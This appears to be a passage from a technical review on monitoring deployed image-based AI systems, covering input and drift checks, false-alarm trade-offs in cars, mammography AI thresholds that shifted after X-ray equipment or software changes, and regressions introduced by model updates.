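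Even without distribution shift, the guarantee covers only the average over all images. Coverage of 95% by day and 45% at night meets a 90% guarantee if nine in ten images are taken by day. Engineers can set a separate cut-off for night driving, but only if they anticipate the need for one and have labelled night images.

### Checking the image before the network uses it

Input checks measure properties such as brightness, blur and noise and compare them with limits. *Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes such checks for a network that inspects welds on Renault rear axles. Engineers made test images progressively darker, brighter or more blurred, and set the limits where the network's performance dropped sharply. An independent laboratory then tested the checks on 11,000 images. They flagged 90% to 100% of the images with medium or heavy degradation, but also raised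 many false alarms. The laboratory counted an alarm as correct if the image was degraded, even if the network's result for the weld was correct, so the test does not show how many of the network's errors the checks would prevent.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), concludes that simple input checks are good at detecting sensor defects and changes in light or weather, but poor at detecting new kinds of object or familiar objects with an unfamiliar appearance. For example, a sharp, well-lit photograph of an overturned lorry passes every test of brightness and blur, as does a sharp, well-lit picture from a misaligned camera.

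### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

An out-of-distribution score measures how far an input lies from the training data. It may use the image itself or the network's internal values. For example, a monitor can store the internal values for thousands of training images and measure how far a new image's values are from their nearest neighbours. This can reveal changes in content that a brightness check misses. However, Ferreira and colleagues stress that how unusual an image is does not always indicate whether it is dangerous.

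*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the limits of a normal approach. The second measured brightness, saturation, edges and the variety of pixel values, and rejected images with extreme values. The third checked whether the network's internal values lay within the ranges recorded during correct detections. The test used 2,212 simulated images, and the network got 20% of them wrong by a strict standard.

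| Monitor | Images rejected | Network's errors caught | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 21% | 23% | 22% |
| Image properties | 19% | 20% | 21% |
| Internal values | 11% | 20% | 38% |
| All three together | 41% | 48% | 24% |

Catching almost half the errors was little better than chance, because rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Only the monitor of internal values did clearly better.

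The results changed when the team added noise to the images. At the lightest of three levels, the image-property monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of the images, including the two-thirds that the network had handled correctly. At the heaviest level, the network got 82% of the images wrong, and the monitor of internal values caught only 6% of those errors. This monitor examines the values behind each box the network draws, so it probably has nothing to check when the network finds no runway. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images has the same limitation.

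In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested monitors on a detector that sometimes misses people in photographs. They scored each monitor by how often it ranked a random image with a missed person as riskier than one with no missed person, so 50% is chance. Three out-of-distribution methods, which look for unusual inputs, scored between 52% and 54%. Most of the images in which the detector missed someone were evidently not unusual.

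### Comparing sensors, models and moments

Zimmermann and colleagues did much better with a monitor that compares two networks. It converts the internal values of the detector and a general-purpose image network to a common form, then measures the angle between them. If the angle is large, the two networks represent the image differently, and the monitor rejects it. The monitor scored 93% in the same test. When the researchers set it to reject 5% of safe images, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the remaining images, compared with 64.3% in the full set.

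The comparison favours the new monitor because, unlike the three older methods, it was trained on examples of the detector's failures. Its advantage was smaller in rain, snow and fog, where the share of people found rose only from 66% to 71%. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for unfamiliar kinds of image as well, but its results for those average 34%. The second network also adds computing time, which the team has not yet measured.

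Disagreement between two sensors can reveal a misalignment that neither sensor's data would reveal alone. *Cal or No Cal?* (2025) credits Levinson and Thrun with the first method based on this principle, which predates the learned versions. Their method matched LiDAR data to image edges, as does the correction method that Ma and Yan tested. Such a comparison can miss a fault that affects both sensors in the same way. For example, if a roof rack carrying the camera and the LiDAR tilts, the two sensors stay aligned with each other.

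Cholakkal and colleagues report that their system detects a drift of 0.08° and 1.6 centimetres from two consecutive frames, which takes about a fifth of a second at ten frames per second. That angle is a third of the system's average error for a single frame. The result is plausible only if most of that error stays the same from one frame to the next and so cancels out when the system checks for a change.

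Consistency checks compare successive outputs. If a pedestrian is detected in one frame, not in the next, and again in the third, the detector probably missed them in the second. Such checks also catch labels that change between frames and boxes that jump or change size. They miss errors that persist across frames. For example, a skewed camera might shift every pedestrian's detected position half a metre to one side, or the detector might never find a particular pedestrian.

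Tahiraj and colleagues built a LiDAR monitor that uses motion to reveal some steady errors. It did best when the sensor had turned about all three axes, where it caught 95% of cases. Kaakai and Raffi propose combining checks of the present frame and the recent past with a forecast from the current trend. They argue that a well-designed system can tolerate one wrong answer but may not tolerate a long run of them. Only the check of the present frame was ready for testing when they published.

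### Drift in batches of data

A change too small to notice in one image may be clear across a thousand. Drift detection compares a recent batch of inputs with a reference batch, often from the time of the original tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the batches on one property, such as brightness. For every brightness level, it calculates the share of images in each batch below that level, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. If both batches contain 1,000 images and nothing has changed, that difference exceeds about 0.06 only 5% of the time.

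Larger batches make the test more sensitive. With 100,000 images in each batch, the limit falls to about 0.006, so the test will raise alarms over changes that make no practical difference. Smaller batches miss more changes. Collecting a batch also takes time, since a clinic that takes 50 images a day needs 20 working days to collect 1,000. An engineer who tests 20 properties every day at the 5% level will get about one false alarm a day when nothing has changed.

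A real change in the inputs does not always affect performance. In Dario and colleagues' medium fog, the image-property monitor rejected 79% of images, compared with 19% of clean ones, so a drift detector using the same properties would have raised an alarm almost at once. But the network's error rate rose only from 20% to 26%. With medium frosted-glass blur, the monitor rejected 19% of images, the same as for clean ones, although the network's error rate almost doubled to 39%.

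### How long it takes to notice missed cancers

To measure performance directly, engineers need to know the correct answers, which can take years to collect. Suppose software that screens for cancer has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it finds 80% of the cancers present, and that a change of scanner reduces this to 70%. A hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if sensitivity has not changed. The standard formula for a one-sided test gives the number of confirmed cancers it needs:

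*n* = [1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 109

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. If 8 in 1,000 people screened have cancer, a sample of 109 cancers requires about 13,600 screens. A hospital that screens 10,000 people a year would need 16 months to reach that number. It would then have to wait longer, because many missed cancers are found only when patients develop symptoms or return for their next screening. By then the software would have missed about 11 more of the 109 cancers than it would have at its old sensitivity.

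Smaller losses take much longer to detect. A fall from 80% to 75% requires about 420 cancers, or 52,000 screens.

The recall rate gives much faster feedback, because the hospital knows at once whom it has called back. By the same formula, the hospital needs only about 820 screens to notice a rise in the recall rate from 5% to 7%. But the recall rate does not measure sensitivity, and it could stay the same if the software started missing more cancers while calling back more healthy people.

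### Fewer false alarms or faster warnings

Cars have the opposite difficulty, since they collect so many images that even a low false-alarm rate causes constant alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of safe images, the rate that Zimmermann and colleagues chose, would flag about 5,400 an hour at 30 frames per second. The usual remedy is to wait for several flagged frames in a row. The table shows the effect if errors in successive frames are independent, for severe degradation that the monitor flags in 90% of frames and mild degradation that it flags in 50%:

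| Flagged frames needed in a row | False alarms | Average delay, severe degradation | Average delay, mild degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,400 an hour | 0.04 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | about 13 an hour | 0.12 s | 0.5 s |
| 5 | about one in 30 hours | 0.23 s | 2.1 s |

At 110 km/h, a car travels about 64 metres in 2.1 seconds. The trade-off is worse in practice than in the table because successive frames are nearly identical. A shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause one in the next few too, so waiting for five alarms in a row removes far fewer false alarms than calculated.

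A monitor can also raise fewer false alarms by ignoring errors that cannot cause harm. For example, if a detector misses a pedestrian on the far pavement, the car does not need to react. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) separates hazardous misperceptions, which would lead to a collision, from harmless ones, and argues that a monitor should ideally intervene only in the hazardous cases. Such a monitor has to assess the traffic situation as well as the image, so it can make more kinds of error.

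### What has to happen after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the system can do something safer than carry on. In Kaakai and Raffi's design, a separate controller receives the outputs of both the network and the monitor and selects the next action. For a weld, the controller could refer the decision to a human inspector. If enough radiologists are available, a hospital can have them read the images without the software, and it may later change the decision threshold.

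Ferreira and colleagues note that a backup, such as a second sensor or software that removes noise, may help when the image is bad. Neither helps when the image shows a kind of object that the network never learned to recognise. The system then has to choose an action that is safe without a better prediction, such as slowing down.

If a driver needs ten seconds to look up, understand the situation and take control, a car at 110 km/h travels about 300 metres before the handover, and something must steer it for that distance. The alarm therefore has to come while the system can still drive, or a backup has to take over. Ferreira and colleagues describe research on monitors that try to predict failures from past occasions when a human had to take control.

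Automatic emergency braking leaves no time to hand control to the driver. SMIRK, for example, starts checking for pedestrians less than four seconds before a possible collision, so a driver who first learns then that the camera is blocked can hardly use the information. The system has to warn the driver when the camera becomes blocked, as Tesla's degradation detection system is meant to do.

Stopping is a good response for a welding line but can be dangerous for a car in the fast lane. An aircraft on its final approach cannot stop at all. The crew can abandon the landing and try again, but this does not help if the monitor rejects 41% of the images on every approach. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like theirs still interrupt the system too often for safety-critical use.

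The fallback may also fail for the same reason as the network. For example, when a car hands over control because fog has obscured its camera's view, the driver has to see through the same fog.

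## Hospital records of screening AI after equipment changes

Breast screening programmes keep unusually complete records, including the X-ray images, each reader's decision and the cancers diagnosed later. Researchers can run an AI system on several years of these images and see whether its results shifted after a hospital changed its equipment.

In the UK, women aged 50 to 70 have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. Two trained readers examine the images and decide whether to call the woman back for further tests, and in many services a third reader settles disagreements. AI products for this work give each set of images a score and recommend calling the woman back if the score reaches the decision threshold.

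### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

The best-documented case comes from the screening service in Aberdeen. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the commercial system Mia on 55,916 screens from 2016 to 2019. Mia processed stored images after the fact, so it did not affect anyone's care. The images came from five X-ray units of the same model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, and the team initially knew of no differences between them.

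Mia's maker, Kheiron, supplied a threshold of 0.1117 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that threshold, Mia would have called back 47.7% of the women, whereas the screening service had called back 5.0%. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from several manufacturers, including Hologic, but had never evaluated it on this Hologic model. Kheiron then calculated a new threshold, 0.2938, from a sample of Aberdeen's screens with known outcomes.

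The team charted Mia's monthly recall rate at the new threshold and found that it jumped on four of the X-ray units, at a different time on each. Mia itself had not changed. The mammogram files' headers, which record details such as the machine, exposure and software version, showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the units' own software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

| | Software 1.7 | Software 1.8 |
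|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| Cancers the first reader called back (sensitivity) | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| Healthy women the first reader did not call back (specificity) | 95.1% | 95.6% |

The human readers did no worse after the upgrade. Their sensitivity after the upgrade could be anywhere from about 78% to 94%, because the estimate is based on only 66 cancers. But their recall rate did not jump the way Mia's did.

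A threshold low enough for version 1.7 made Mia call back a quarter to a third of the women on version 1.8, and one high enough for version 1.8 would have made it miss more cancers on version 1.7. Kheiron therefore calculated a separate threshold for each version, the score at which sensitivity equalled specificity. This was 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. The data from after the upgrade included so few cancers that the hospital had to supply 35 more. Kheiron also had to count some women as healthy without waiting three years for their next screen.

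The team tested the two thresholds on 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used to set them. With these thresholds in place of the original, Mia's recalls fell from 21,929 to 5,896. Of 303 cancers, it flagged 277, down from 298, while the first reader had flagged 261. Mia's recall rate was still 13.0%, against 5.4% for the first reader and a UK limit of 9% for the whole double-reading process. The rate was high partly because of Kheiron's rule for choosing thresholds, since a specificity of 87.6% means recalling about one healthy woman in eight.

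### How far the records identify the cause

The upgrade is the likely cause of the change in Mia's recall rate because the units received it at different times, one in about September 2016 and two others in early 2019. A change in the women attending or in the season should have affected the rate on all the units at about the same time. A fifth unit kept the old software and could have served as a comparison, but it does not appear in the published chart.

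The records do not show which part of the upgrade was responsible. An X-ray unit's software alters the raw image to suit the human eye before anyone sees it. The 2023 paper reports only that the upgrade included several enhancements that may affect the images. This account is hard to reconcile with the one in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026), which describes a change in sharpness that people could hardly see and names a different version, 1.10.0.412, whose listed changes include a higher X-ray dose for thinner breasts.

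The most direct test would be to process the same raw images with both versions and compare Mia's scores, but hospitals seldom keep raw images, so their records don't allow this. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. They artificially sharpened stored mammograms, and the balance between their own model's sensitivity and specificity changed immediately. This shows that sharpening can cause such a jump, but not that it caused the one in Aberdeen.

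After an update to software for ultrasound scans that measure the stiffness of breast lumps, some models still performed well but others generalised poorly, according to *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* (2025).

### How a shift in scores changes the errors

A threshold can fail even when the AI still distinguishes cancers from healthy breasts as well as before, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the scores of healthy women are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of women with cancer are normally distributed with mean 2.5 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of the healthy women and 80% of the women with cancer.

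If new X-ray software added 0.5 to every score, the system would flag 12.6% of the healthy women and 91% of the cancers. If the software subtracted 0.5, the system would flag only 1.6% of the healthy women, but also only 64% of the cancers. The table gives the results for 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer. In its last row, the cancers' scores fall by 1 and the other scores stay the same.

| Change in scores | Healthy women flagged | Cancers flagged | Recall rate | AUC |
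|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 496 | 64 of 80 | 5.6% | 0.96 |
| All rise by 0.5 | 1,251 | 73 of 80 | 13.2% | 0.96 |
| All fall by 0.5 | 159 | 51 of 80 | 2.1% | 0.96 |
| Only cancers fall, by 1 | 496 | 35 of 80 | 5.3% | 0.86 |

AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy case. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their ranking, so the AUC stays the same. A hospital that checked only the AUC would see nothing wrong in the second and third rows.

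Staff would soon complain about the upward shift, because it more than doubles their work. The downward shift is harder to notice because it reduces their work, and the 13 extra missed cancers are discovered only later. Charting the recall rate would reveal either shift within a few hundred screens, if staff treated a fall as seriously as a rise. Moving the threshold by 0.5 in the same direction as the scores would then restore the original performance exactly.

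In the last row, the recall rate barely changes and the model now scores many cancers like healthy tissue, so neither the chart nor a new threshold helps much.

### Thresholds from 2016 in clinics of 2023

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, watched a threshold fail during live screening. They ran Google's mammography system on 9,266 screens at 12 sites belonging to two London screening services, without letting its results influence the women's care. They had set the thresholds on images from around 2016. After about two weeks they compared the recall rates with those of the first human readers and adjusted the thresholds:

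| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The team wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. After the adjustment, service 1 narrowly met that target, but the gap at service 2 was still more than five points. Recall rates also varied a lot from week to week, so two weeks of data is an unreliable basis for a new threshold.

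The AUC was 0.98 in both the older records and the new screens, as expected from the worked example if all the scores had shifted together. But the new screens included only 73 cancers, all found by normal screening within a few months. The AUC therefore shows that the system still ranked those cancers well, but not how it ranked cancers that the readers missed.

The London records are weaker evidence about cause than Aberdeen's because several things had changed since 2016. The services had newer machines, and the human readers, especially at service 2, were calling back fewer healthy women. The share of women with cancer also differed between the two periods of the trial.

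The older records give a reason to suspect the machines. In those records, the system called back 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Aberdeen, and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor, the Lorad Selenia. So two AI systems from different companies called back unexpectedly many women imaged on the same newer model.

### One threshold for three makes of machine

A Swiss study found the more dangerous shift, scores that were too low, on Philips machines. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran ProFound AI, a commercial system that gives scores from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from six sites. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE machines and 3 on Philips machines. Among the cancers that screening had found, the medians were 75, 74 and 28 respectively.

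Blum and colleagues first chose the single threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which was 23. They then repeated the calculation for each machine:

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at the general threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Cancers found | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged at that threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
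| Cancers found | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

At the general threshold, the system missed 12 of the 33 cancers that human readers had found on the Philips machines, compared with 4 of 82 on the other two. A manager looking only at the share of women flagged might have thought the Philips machines the best of the three, because their 5.0% was the only figure close to the readers' own rate of suspicious findings.

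Separate thresholds reduced the number of flagged women by almost a third and slightly increased the number of cancers found. They did not bring the AI's results on Philips machines up to those of the usual double reading (77.1% against 94.3%). Blum and colleagues suspect that the model had seen too few Philips images in training. An executive of the model's maker said the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues suggest that it may be best not to use the AI at all on a machine with results like those from Philips.

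These percentages are rough because the Philips figures are based on 35 cancers and the GE figures on 21. The team also used the same mammograms to choose the thresholds and to measure their performance, which tends to overstate it. The machines were mostly at different sites, so the women screened on them differed too. However, Philips scores were still about ten points lower after the team adjusted for age, breast density and medical history, so the difference in scores is much better established than the exact thresholds.

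Separate thresholds also make the scores harder for radiologists to interpret. A score of 20 is above the threshold on a Philips machine but far below it on a Siemens machine. A radiologist used to Siemens scores may wrongly dismiss a suspicious finding that scores 20 on a Philips machine.

### How many configurations are in use

One threshold per AI product might be enough if every X-ray unit in a country ran the same software with the same settings. To check whether this is true in the UK, Mackenzie and colleagues collected header data from 498 mammography systems, using images that hospitals take of a standard plastic test object during quality checks. The data came from 28 of the 35 medical physics services they approached.

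Each of the seven machine models in the audit had two to seven software versions in use and three to ten image-processing versions or settings. The 126 Selenia Dimensions units had seven software versions. Siemens machines ran at 80% to 150% of the manufacturer's standard X-ray dose, and a higher dose gives a less grainy image. One screening centre used processing settings found on no other Siemens machine in the audit.

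The team also followed 26 Hologic units over 14 years. Between two and six software versions were in use at a time. One version lasted ten years and others lasted only one or two years, so a hospital could not plan to recheck its AI at a regular interval.

Mackenzie and colleagues did not run any AI on the images, and some of these differences may not affect it. The audit therefore shows how often the conditions for an Aberdeen-style jump arise, but not how often a jump follows. It also shows that headers are limited as a warning system, because manufacturers store the processing settings in different places, often as strings of letters and numbers with no key, and two units with the same software version can have different settings.

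### New scanners at the Mayo Clinic

Equipment changes also cause problems for AI outside mammography. The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, uses a model to outline the arteries of the neck and brain in CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images). Specialists correct the outlines and turn them into 3D pictures for doctors. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that the model began to fail increasingly often during 2024.

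The specialists reported the failures one by one, but each looked different and nobody could find the pattern. At the annual review, the team compared all the failed scans with the successful ones. Most failures came from new photon-counting scanners, which use a different kind of X-ray detector, but many scans from those machines had been processed successfully. The cause was image size. The new scanners often produced larger images and thinner slices than the model's developers had planned for, and the program could run for over an hour before it stopped.

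The team stopped sending the model images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and began work on a new model. Until the new model was ready, specialists outlined the arteries in those scans by hand, which raised the typical time from 19 minutes to 44.

Unlike Aberdeen's jump, these failures were obvious because the model produced no outline, but finding the cause still required reviewing many cases together. Cook and colleagues now receive an automatic alert when an image arrives from a scanner model that the AI has not processed before. A similar alert for software versions could have flagged Aberdeen's upgrade as soon as the first post-upgrade images arrived.

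### Who can recalibrate

Setting the AI's threshold properly requires its scores for women screened on the current equipment and a record of which of them were later diagnosed with cancer. Usually no single organisation has enough of both.

A hospital's own records contain too few cancer diagnoses to reset the AI's threshold soon after an equipment change. Kheiron used 118 cancers to set Aberdeen's first threshold and 97 to set the second. At 8 cancers per 1,000 screens, collecting 100 takes about 12,500 screens. Aberdeen carried out about 18,600 screens a year, so this would have taken eight months even if it had upgraded every unit on the same day, and more than three years for one unit out of five. De Vries and colleagues also doubt that many centres have the technical skill to adjust thresholds themselves.

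A hospital can quickly match the recall rate to a target, as the London team did, since this needs no diagnoses. It can also detect changes in its images. In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) suggest that hospitals record the characteristics of their images when they accept an AI system and re-evaluate the system when those characteristics change. In practice, monitoring frequently depends on informal feedback from users and occasional audits, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026).

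The vendor has the expertise and may receive scores from many hospitals, but it usually lacks the diagnoses. Roschewitz and colleagues, several of whom worked for Kheiron, developed a correction that does not need diagnoses. It uses about 500 recent cases from the changed machine and about 1,000 from before the change, and matches scores that have the same relative rank in each set. In the worked example, scores fell by 0.5, so a score of 1.145 now has the rank that 1.645 used to have, and the program converts 1.145 to 1.645. A busy screening site can collect 500 cases in days.

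The correction assumes that the mix of patients has stayed the same and only the images have changed. If more women have cancer, the correction will lower their scores and hide the increase. This is plausible, because a rise in alerts can come from sicker patients. In April 2020, soon after its first COVID-19 admissions, the University of Michigan paused a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that the model's performance may have deteriorated, but that even accurate alerts can disrupt an overstretched hospital.

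For this reason Roschewitz and colleagues suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that people can look for other explanations. Neither the correction nor a new threshold can repair the damage in the last row of the worked example. Regulators must also agree in advance to an automatic change to a medical device's output.

When a vendor sets the threshold for its own system, someone else should also check it. In Aberdeen, Kheiron calculated the thresholds, and university data scientists measured the results in a secure workspace that the company could not access.

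A national screening body is best placed to solve the shortage of cancer cases, because it can pool data from units with the same model, software and settings. If 50 units ran one version and each screened at Aberdeen's average pace, they would perform 12,500 screens in less than four weeks. The diagnoses would take longer, but the threshold would no longer depend on the few cases at one hospital. De Vries and colleagues proposed a similar national framework, with representative datasets for setting thresholds. The medical physics services that supplied the audit's data already visit the machines for quality checks, so they could report which versions are in use.

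Recalibration also requires time and approval. When the Aberdeen service tried a later version of Mia in 2023, Kheiron advised recalibrating it first. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* that time and governance constraints prevented this, so the team used thresholds based on its older records. Mia's recall rate was 14.6%, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. The difference could reflect chance, newer X-ray software or the new version of Mia.

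Human review limited the harm from the extra flags. Mia flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had not called back. Senior readers reviewed these cases, called back 55 of the women and found 11 more cancers. Cases that Mia mistakenly scores too low to flag do not get this extra review.

The Aberdeen team also froze all changes to its X-ray units during the 2023 trial, which is practical for seven months but not for the ten or more years that a machine may be in service. Mackenzie and colleagues warn that a hospital sometimes cannot reverse a software upgrade, even if the AI then performs worse. It is therefore safest to check whether a threshold exists for the new version before the engineer installs it.

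## Comparisons before and after software updates

In Aberdeen, the X-ray machines changed while the AI stayed the same. When a maker replaces the AI model itself, researchers can run the old and new versions on the same images and compare their outputs case by case. A new version is often better on average but fails on some cases that the old one handled correctly.

### Why a better model makes new mistakes

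Suppose engineers test two versions of a pedestrian detector on 1,000 cases, and the number of errors falls from 50 to 40:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 935 | 15 | 950 |
| Old version wrong | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The update corrected 25 errors and introduced 15, so more than a third of the new version's errors are regressions. Error totals alone don't show this, because they would be the same with ten corrections and no regressions, or with 50 corrections and 40 regressions. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates the problem with two updates that have the same net effect, although one breaks one case in ten and the other breaks three in ten.

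The totals also count every error equally, however serious it is. If the 25 corrections are signposts that the old version mistook for people, and the 15 regressions are children that the new version misses at dusk, the update has made the car more dangerous. The average improvement is also uncertain. The two versions differ on 40 cases, and if each version were equally likely to be right in each case, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would occur about 15% of the time.

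Regressions happen partly because training starts from random weights. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in those starting weights. Each copy was right on 78.3% of the test images, but on 10.4% of the images one copy was right and the other wrong. Replacing one copy with the other would therefore introduce errors on about 5% of the images and correct errors on about as many. Even when they replaced a classifier from 2012 with a far more accurate one, 3% of the images went from right to wrong.

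Teaching a model new categories is another cause of regressions, because it leaves less room between the old ones. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) trained a network on half the categories in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and then a new network of the same design on all of them. The error rate on the original categories rose from 25.6% to 28.4%, and 9.2% of the test images regressed. In a smaller demonstration, adding dogs interfered with recognising cats. A carmaker that teaches its detector to recognise electric scooters should therefore test it again on cyclists and pedestrians.

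An update can also make a model easier to fool with deliberately altered inputs. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) counts this loss of robustness separately from ordinary regressions.

### Two versions on the same Norwegian mammograms

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of the commercial system Transpara on 117,709 examinations from Norway's breast screening programme. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer. Radiologists had read all the images without Transpara between 2009 and 2018, so the researchers knew which women later developed cancer. They counted cancers found at screening separately from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings.

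| Examinations with a score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 642 of 737 (87.1%) | 689 of 737 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancers | 90 of 200 (45.0%) | 89 of 200 (44.5%) |
| No cancer diagnosed | about 11,230 (9.6%) | about 11,830 (10.1%) |
| Healthy women whom radiologists had called back | 774 of 3,071 (25.2%) | 963 of 3,071 (31.4%) |

The new version gave the top score to about 600 more examinations of healthy women. Roughly a third of the increase came from examinations after which radiologists had also called the women back unnecessarily, although these made up under 3% of all examinations.

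The consequences of the extra scores of 10 depend on how a clinic uses them. In the Swedish trial MASAI, two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10 and one read the rest. Under that rule, the update would have sent about 640 more examinations to a second reader, including 47 more of the cancers found at screening. Larsen and colleagues did not test how the scores would influence radiologists, so the effect on the recall rate is unknown.

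The totals for interval cancers barely changed, but individual scores did. With the new version, 23 of these cancers gained a score of 10 and 24 lost it. Both radiologists had judged 20 of those 24 examinations normal, so the old version's score would have been the only warning. Among the cancers found at screening, 58 gained a score of 10 and 11 lost it.

The cancers that lost the top score may also have been more dangerous. Among graded invasive tumours found at screening, six of the ten that lost the top score were grade 3, the most aggressive grade, compared with nine of the 45 that gained it. Ten tumours are too few to establish a pattern, and Larsen and colleagues found no obvious explanation for the changes. All the images came from one model of Siemens machine, so a clinic with other equipment could see different regressions.

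### Faster answers from test sets

Larsen and colleagues had years of follow-up to use. A hospital that has just received an update needs to assess it sooner, and can do so by testing it on a set of difficult cases with known diagnoses. The UK's PERFORMS scheme already uses such sets to assess the people who read mammograms.

*Keeping AI on track* (Taib et al., 2025) compared two versions of Lunit's mammography system on ten PERFORMS sets, 600 cases in all. The AUC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one, a difference that chance could explain. Specificity was 87.4% and 88.2% respectively, compared with an average of 79.0% for more than 1,200 human readers. The readers' specificity may be unusually low because the sets contain far more cancers than normal screening does, which can make readers call back more women than they would in a clinic.

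The UK test makes a large overall loss unlikely, but results for individual cases can change even when the averages stay similar, as they did for the Norwegian interval cancers. Readers took these tests between 2012 and 2023, so good results on them do not guarantee good results on images from a machine installed since. A hospital could add a few hundred recent images of its own, at least to check whether the scores have shifted.

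A shift in scores did cause problems in another Lunit product, which looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* found that the newer version was more accurate overall, mainly because it did better on older men who had previously had the disease. But the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61. According to *Beyond overall accuracy*, keeping the old threshold reduced specificity from 45.8% to 23.1%, which means about 770 false alarms instead of 540 for every 1,000 people without tuberculosis. Resetting the threshold brought sensitivity back to 90%, but specificity was then not significantly better than the old version's, so a clinic using that threshold would have gained little from the update's higher overall accuracy.

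### Training the new model to keep old successes

Developers can reduce regressions during training. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the old model's answers, mainly where those answers were right:

*L* = *L*₀ + λ Σ (α + β*r*ᵢ) × *D*ᵢ

*L*₀ is the usual training error, and *D*ᵢ measures how far the new model's raw scores for image *i* are from the old model's. *r*ᵢ is 1 if the old model classified the image correctly and 0 otherwise. The constant α sets how strongly the new model must resemble the old one on all images. β adds to this on images the old model classified correctly, because copying it equally everywhere would also preserve its mistakes. λ sets the weight of the whole penalty.

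They tested this by training the same network design twice on ImageNet:

| Method | Parameters | New model's error rate | Images that regressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 12 million | 30.3% | 6.44% |
| Extra weight on images the old model got right | 12 million | 29.3% | 5.72% |
| Penalty for moving away from the old model's scores | 12 million | 30.5% | 2.35% |
| Groups of networks in place of both models | 187 million | 26.0% | 1.70% |

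The penalty removed almost two-thirds of the regressions and raised the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Averaging the outputs of many networks did even better because their random differences partly cancel, but it needs about 16 times as many parameters, which is a heavy load for a car's computer.

Ricci and colleagues combined a similar penalty with a way of protecting old categories when a model learns new ones. During training, the program adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the new categories, so the network has to learn the old categories more thoroughly to tell them apart. The program removes the bonus before the network is used. In an ImageNet test that also moved to a larger network, regressions fell from 6.14% to 3.49% of images, and the overall error rate fell from 26.4% to 25.5%. The method required training one extra reference model. A rival method that learned from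 eight extra models had regressions on 4.27% of images.

Even the best single network in these tests introduced new errors on more than one image in 50. The images were everyday photographs, so the figures do not predict the error rate for a braking system or a scanner, but they are a reason to expect some regressions after any retraining.

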